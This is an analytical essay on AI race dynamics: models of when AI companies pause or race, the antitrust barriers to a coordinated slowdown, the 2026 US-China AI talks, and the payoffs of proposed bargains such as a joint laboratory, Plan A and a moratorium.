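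In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can pause and restart while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading company has moved beyond what is known to be safe. The companies race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. If a leader gets too far ahead while they are pacing themselves, it pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, depending largely on what each company expects of the other. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

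If a company can keep a new model secret for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an understanding between them more tempting. AI companies do use models internally before releasing them to the public. Embedded evaluators could therefore do more for restraint than Gan's analysis of the accord implies, if rivals learned what the evaluators found. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

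Risk also rises with the number of competitors. In the main version of Gan's model, two companies put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk, while four put in 95% and run an 81% risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, although it divides a fixed pool of resources among more companies, whereas Gan gives each new company its own computing power. As the number of companies grows, each one shifts resources from safety to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a certain industry size, the companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. If profit-sharing attracted new competitors, they would therefore add to the danger.

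### Why the companies can't simply agree

Even companies that trusted each other would have trouble making a deal, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they rule some kinds illegal outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could be ruled illegal in this way, since the companies would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

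Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

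The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. A company that stops by itself faces little risk because it has agreed to nothing. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when a dangerous result should trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky. A direct agreement between the companies is riskiest. The features that would make it work, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies need to watch each other closely to stop in time, but antitrust law gives real companies a reason to avoid doing so.

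Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cited the executives' public statements and the July letter. They say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, though they don't object to any company slowing down by itself. In Gan's model, a common rule would move computing power from research to customers, who would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan doesn't claim that customers would be better off overall.

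Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to permit them. The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition. That suspicion is reasonable because an agreement that slows everyone also preserves the leaders' positions.

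Felstead points out that a law requiring every company to slow down would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei proposed such a law in his November plan, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

Companies that wanted to share their profits could face the same obstacle. In 1969, the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had agreed to pool their profits, partly because pooling gave them less reason to compete. The following year, Congress allowed struggling newspapers to make such agreements. AI companies would probably need similar permission, and they would have to justify it despite being some of the most valuable companies in the world.

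## The United States and China: what a bargain over AI would have to share

A law that slowed every American AI company would still leave Chinese companies free to race. Only a bargain between the two governments could cover both. The two presidents met in May, September and November 2026 and agreed to talk about AI's dangers. They did not agree to slow down, and none of the published terms would give the loser of the race a share of the winner's gains.

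### Rival plans and a chip for sale

In July 2025, the two governments published AI plans three days apart. The American plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, describes a contest for global dominance and calls for selling American AI systems to allies while keeping advanced chips from adversaries. In Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for governing AI globally and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also offered to help developing countries with infrastructure and training. Both governments were willing to share AI with other countries, partly to win them over, but neither offered to share it with the other.

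The United States did let China buy some computing power. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Earlier rules had kept chips this powerful out of China. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

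Chinese companies ordered few of the chips. Bessent said they were trying to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". They had good reason to try, since the United States could stop allowing the sales. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again to include chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

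### What the two presidents agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The visit led to new bodies for managing trade and investment and, according to Fudan University (2026), brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* argues that Beijing mainly wanted to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

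The first AI talks took place in September, alongside trade negotiations. Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, so the negotiators could not offer chips in exchange for restraint.

When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two sides set up a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, still calls it AI. Neither the American announcement nor later public statements explained what would count as an incident, who would staff the channel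 or what would happen after an alert. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Bessent gave more details of the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development.

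After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) is vaguer. It describes Xi urging both countries to keep AI under human control and doesn't mention military decisions. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

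As far as the published terms show, neither country offered to share AI's gains. The September dialogue covers AI's "benefits", but only as a subject for discussion. The main economic concession was a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods such as farm products and holiday decorations. Neither country made any payment, sale or tariff cut depend on how fast the other developed AI.

### Four proposals for a larger bargain

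Researchers have proposed deals that would go much further. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on AI governance, suggests that the United States use AI's benefits to build a coalition of countries or protect its own lead. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that the two countries should run a laboratory together. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which both countries track their chips, open their research to each other and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that each country might accept a moratorium out of self-interest.

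| Proposal | China would receive | China would give up | The United States would receive | The United States would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic benefit sharing | Money, supervised access to models, defensive technology | Its most dangerous AI development | Partners, or a safer lead | Some income and technology |
| Joint laboratory | Half the profits, control and computing power for running models | Its chance of winning outright | Assurance that China won't get ahead | Its lead in models and computing power |
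| Plan A | Access to algorithms and time to catch up | Secrecy about its research and data centres | About ten more years to make AI safe, and inspections in China | Much of its lead, and the same secrecy |
| Moratorium | A lower risk of disaster | Its chance to overtake by cutting corners | A lower risk of disaster | Speed |

China would receive the least power under the first and last proposals, and those are also the easiest for the United States to offer.

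### Why access might not reassure China

*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes two uses for sharing AI's benefits. In the first, countries receive benefits as compensation for adopting safety rules and helping to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The idea comes from the "Chips for Peace" proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, who also led the work on the windfall clause. This could work for countries with no serious prospect of building the most advanced AI themselves, because they would give up little by joining.

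The second use is meant to slow the race. The United States would give rivals benefits such as AI designed only for defence, and in return they would promise to stop their riskiest projects and not steal American models. It would also offer protection and money to allies such as Taiwan that are essential to the chip supply. With a secure lead, American developers could spend more time on safety.

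The essay lists ways to share a model without losing that lead. The United States could offer a model built for one task, or one that is one to three generations old. It could also monitor how customers use the model, slow the model down or cut off their access. Each of these precautions would make the offer less reassuring to Beijing even as it made it safer for Washington. China would depend on a service that the United States could switch off in a crisis, and monitoring would show American officials what Chinese users were working on.

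The essay concedes that the United States might have to share power as well as prosperity to persuade China to stop its most advanced AI work. Otherwise China would face the commitment problem and worry about relative gains, since stopping would help its rival get ahead. If tensions were high, it might even attack American data centres to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage.

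The essay suggests making the exchange in small, reversible steps. China could halt its programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke its word. The United States could also put something valuable in escrow that it would lose if it cheated. But by the essay's own account, very advanced AI could let the leader break almost any promise and suffer little for it, so these measures would only postpone the commitment problem.

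### Splitting the computing power

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China reach the most powerful AI at the same time, so neither could use it to dominate the other. Their proposal relies on the fact that a finished model costs almost nothing to copy. If the leader always gave its rival a copy, the rival would catch up at once. They reject a straightforward agreement to stop building AI because, while countries that give up missiles can spend the money on something else, countries that gave up AI would also lose its benefits for medicine, science and economic growth.

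The leader might keep a better model secret and share an inferior one. To address this, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that is better than any other. It would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, whose merger they suggest calling "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it. Their earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), also proposed two chief executives, one from each country, with equal shares of profit and control. Each country would get its own version of every model, adapted to its political system.

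A copy of a model is of limited use without chips to run it, so the two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally. This is the part of the bargain in which the United States would give up the most. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and China about 15%. If the same figures applied to running models, an equal split would give each country 45%. The United States would hand over 40% of its share, and China's share would triple.

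Unlike payments from the winner, this arrangement would not depend on the leader's goodwill after the race, provided China's half of the chips were in China. But it would work only while the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else. If one country's secret project overtook it, the other would have contributed its best researchers to a laboratory that no longer protected it. The laboratory would also have to settle safety disputes between its two equal owners, and Goldstein and Salib don't explain how it would break a deadlock.

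### Who would accept an equal split?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that deals like Plan A fail because the two countries need incompatible things from them. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. Washington would probably reject those concessions, but if a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to keep China behind.

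Goldstein and Salib answer this kind of objection by imagining a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the end of a ten-mile course, while the opponent starts at the beginning, might reasonably run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should. An equal split is like cancelling, because it preserves today's balance of power. They add that if leads in AI grow by themselves, extra effort near a tie achieves little, since the rival can match it.

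Suppose that in the footrace, winning is worth 1 more than cancelling and losing is worth 4 less. Running is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 80%. A runner with even odds should cancel if losing is worse than winning is good. But a runner who is 90% confident of winning should cancel only if losing is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

The race between the two countries is fairly close in model capabilities but less so in computing power. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The United States had a five-to-one advantage in computing power, according to the 2025 figures. Bessent's remark about Chinese chips suggests that American officials didn't think China was catching up, although he was also defending the restrictions.

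Computing power may matter more if AI increasingly does AI research, because a country with five times as many chips could run far more automated researchers. A seven-month lead might then grow quickly. Goldstein and Salib's own argument implies that a country in this position has more reason to race. They wrote in early 2025, after DeepSeek's r1 model had alarmed Washington, but still thought the best Chinese model was a generation behind. They explicitly argued for a truce in the case where the gap had closed.

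An unequal split might still suit both sides. Suppose the future is worth 100, the winner of a race takes everything, and racing carries a 15% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both countries think the United States has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 68 to the United States and 17 to China. Both would do better under any deal that gives the United States between 68 and 83 and China the rest. An equal split would give the United States only 50, so it would do better by racing. If the odds were even, racing would be worth 42.5 to each country, and both would gain from an equal split.

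Friedman's objection therefore doesn't follow from the size of the American lead alone. It gets stronger if the two countries disagree about the odds. If the United States puts its own chance at 80% and China puts its own at 50%, they demand 68 and 42.5, which add up to more than the 100 available. Like the oil companies that overvalued their land, they would then race even though both could do better with a deal. A higher risk of disaster from racing can make a deal possible again. With these beliefs, some division satisfies both countries once that risk is above about 23%.

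The calculation also leaves out Fearon's point that a smaller share of power now can lead to a still smaller share later. This is probably the best reason to think Beijing would want a nearly equal share, even if a smaller one looked better than its odds in a race.

Friedman also doubts that a better understanding of the danger would be enough to change Chinese leaders' minds. They might fully understand it and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect. The Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its security. The weak demand for H200 chips fits this view, although it doesn't show what China would do if the United States offered it equal control of a joint laboratory.

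### When a moratorium would serve both countries

Roussel and colleagues ask whether the two countries might stop racing without giving each other anything. In their model, each country chooses once whether to race or pause. If a country races and wins, there is a 15% risk of disaster. Pausing removes that risk but slows the country down. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a disaster, each country loses *C*. In this model, unlike the main model of AI racing, a disaster can be worse than a rival's victory.

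Suppose a country has a chance *P* of winning when both make the same choice. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* > 5.2 · *W* · (1 − *P*) − 1

If a country expects its rival to race, it needs a much stronger reason to pause, and the figure in the condition rises from 5.2 to 19.7. The table applies these conditions to two equal countries and to a leader with an 88% chance of winning.

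| Leader's chance of winning | Winner's advantage, *W* | Both can keep pausing if *C* is above | Both can keep racing if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 88% | 1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when the countries are nearly level, which seems to contradict Goldstein and Salib. The table partly supports both. Equal countries can sustain a pause once a disaster would be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but they can also keep racing until it would be almost nine times as bad, because neither dares to stop alone. Between those points, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

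When the gap is large, the laggard is the main obstacle to a pause, because the leader will probably win anyway and so pauses fairly readily. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake. If the United States is far ahead, a moratorium therefore depends mostly on how much China fears a disaster. During a pause in the model, both countries keep competing, but more carefully. The leader still has an 88% chance of winning, so China would be agreeing to a safer race that it would probably lose.

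Sharing the gains would reduce the winner's advantage, *W*. If the loser could count on 30% of what the winner gets, *W* would fall from 1 to 0.7. For equal countries, the harm from a disaster would then need to be only 0.8, rather than 1.6, to sustain a pause. But *W* also includes the military advantage of winning, which payments don't reduce. If half of *W* is military, giving the loser 30% of the economic gains lowers *W* only to 0.85, and the required harm is 1.2.

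The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes opinion polls, a declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and Biden's executive order on AI that year. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in 2025. In Shenzhen, he opposed global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So the U.S. government isn't clearly more worried about AI, even if American voters and researchers are.

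### What verification adds

Verification could change the outcome of the moratorium model more than sharing does. A country that races against a pausing rival gains because the rival doesn't respond. If inspectors caught it immediately and the rival started racing too, it would lose that advantage and be left choosing between both countries pausing and both racing. For two equal countries with a winner's advantage of 1, pausing is worth 0.5 to each and racing is worth 0.425 minus 0.15*C*, where *C* is the harm from a disaster beyond the lost prize. Both should therefore pause even if *C* is zero. As in Fudenberg and Koh's models of companies, slow detection would weaken this effect.

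Plan A relies heavily on verification. According to Friedman, it would require declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI computing power. The United States and China would inspect each other's sites. The plan would also place some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other country could destroy them if the agreement broke down. The AI Futures Project hopes the extra time will let research on controlling AI get ahead of research on making it more powerful.

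Its authors don't expect this to happen. Friedman reports that they individually put the chance at between 3% and 15%, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. They also acknowledge that work on some of the essential monitoring technology is behind schedule or hasn't started, although the scenario has nearly complete monitoring in place within about three years. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres might make a crisis more dangerous, since each country could feel pressure to strike before losing its own.

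Counting chips may also become less informative if researchers find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. One reader raised this possibility in the online discussion of the plan and wanted governments to restrict the publication of such research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, replied that restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another commenter warned that if only the two governments had access to such a method, each could use it secretly and neither could tell whether the other had.

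Goldstein and Salib's plan needs less verification than Plan A. Inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody had a better model than the joint laboratory, rather than understand every model in either country. Goldstein and Salib expect the strongest systems to need huge, conspicuous data centres, so a more efficient way to build AI would threaten their plan too. They cite New START, the treaty under which American and Russian inspectors checked each other's nuclear forces. But those inspections broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so even a working verification system may not survive a serious conflict over something else.

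More broadly, Friedman argues that verification can reveal cheating but can't make either country want the deal. Both would also have to trust the inspectors, the initial count of chips and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. The nuclear bargain had similar inspections, but most of the countries inspected were agreeing not to build a weapon they didn't yet have. The United States and China would be limiting programmes that both consider central to their future power.

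Friedman thinks cooperation should start with narrower commitments that each side can reverse, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and human control over nuclear weapons. By December 2026, the two governments had agreed to an incident channel and planned to compare testing methods, much as American companies had agreed to safety controls in the White House Accord. Friedman also suggests relaxing export controls in return for specific commitments from China. The United States allowed H200 chip sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, but it didn't ask China to slow AI development in exchange.
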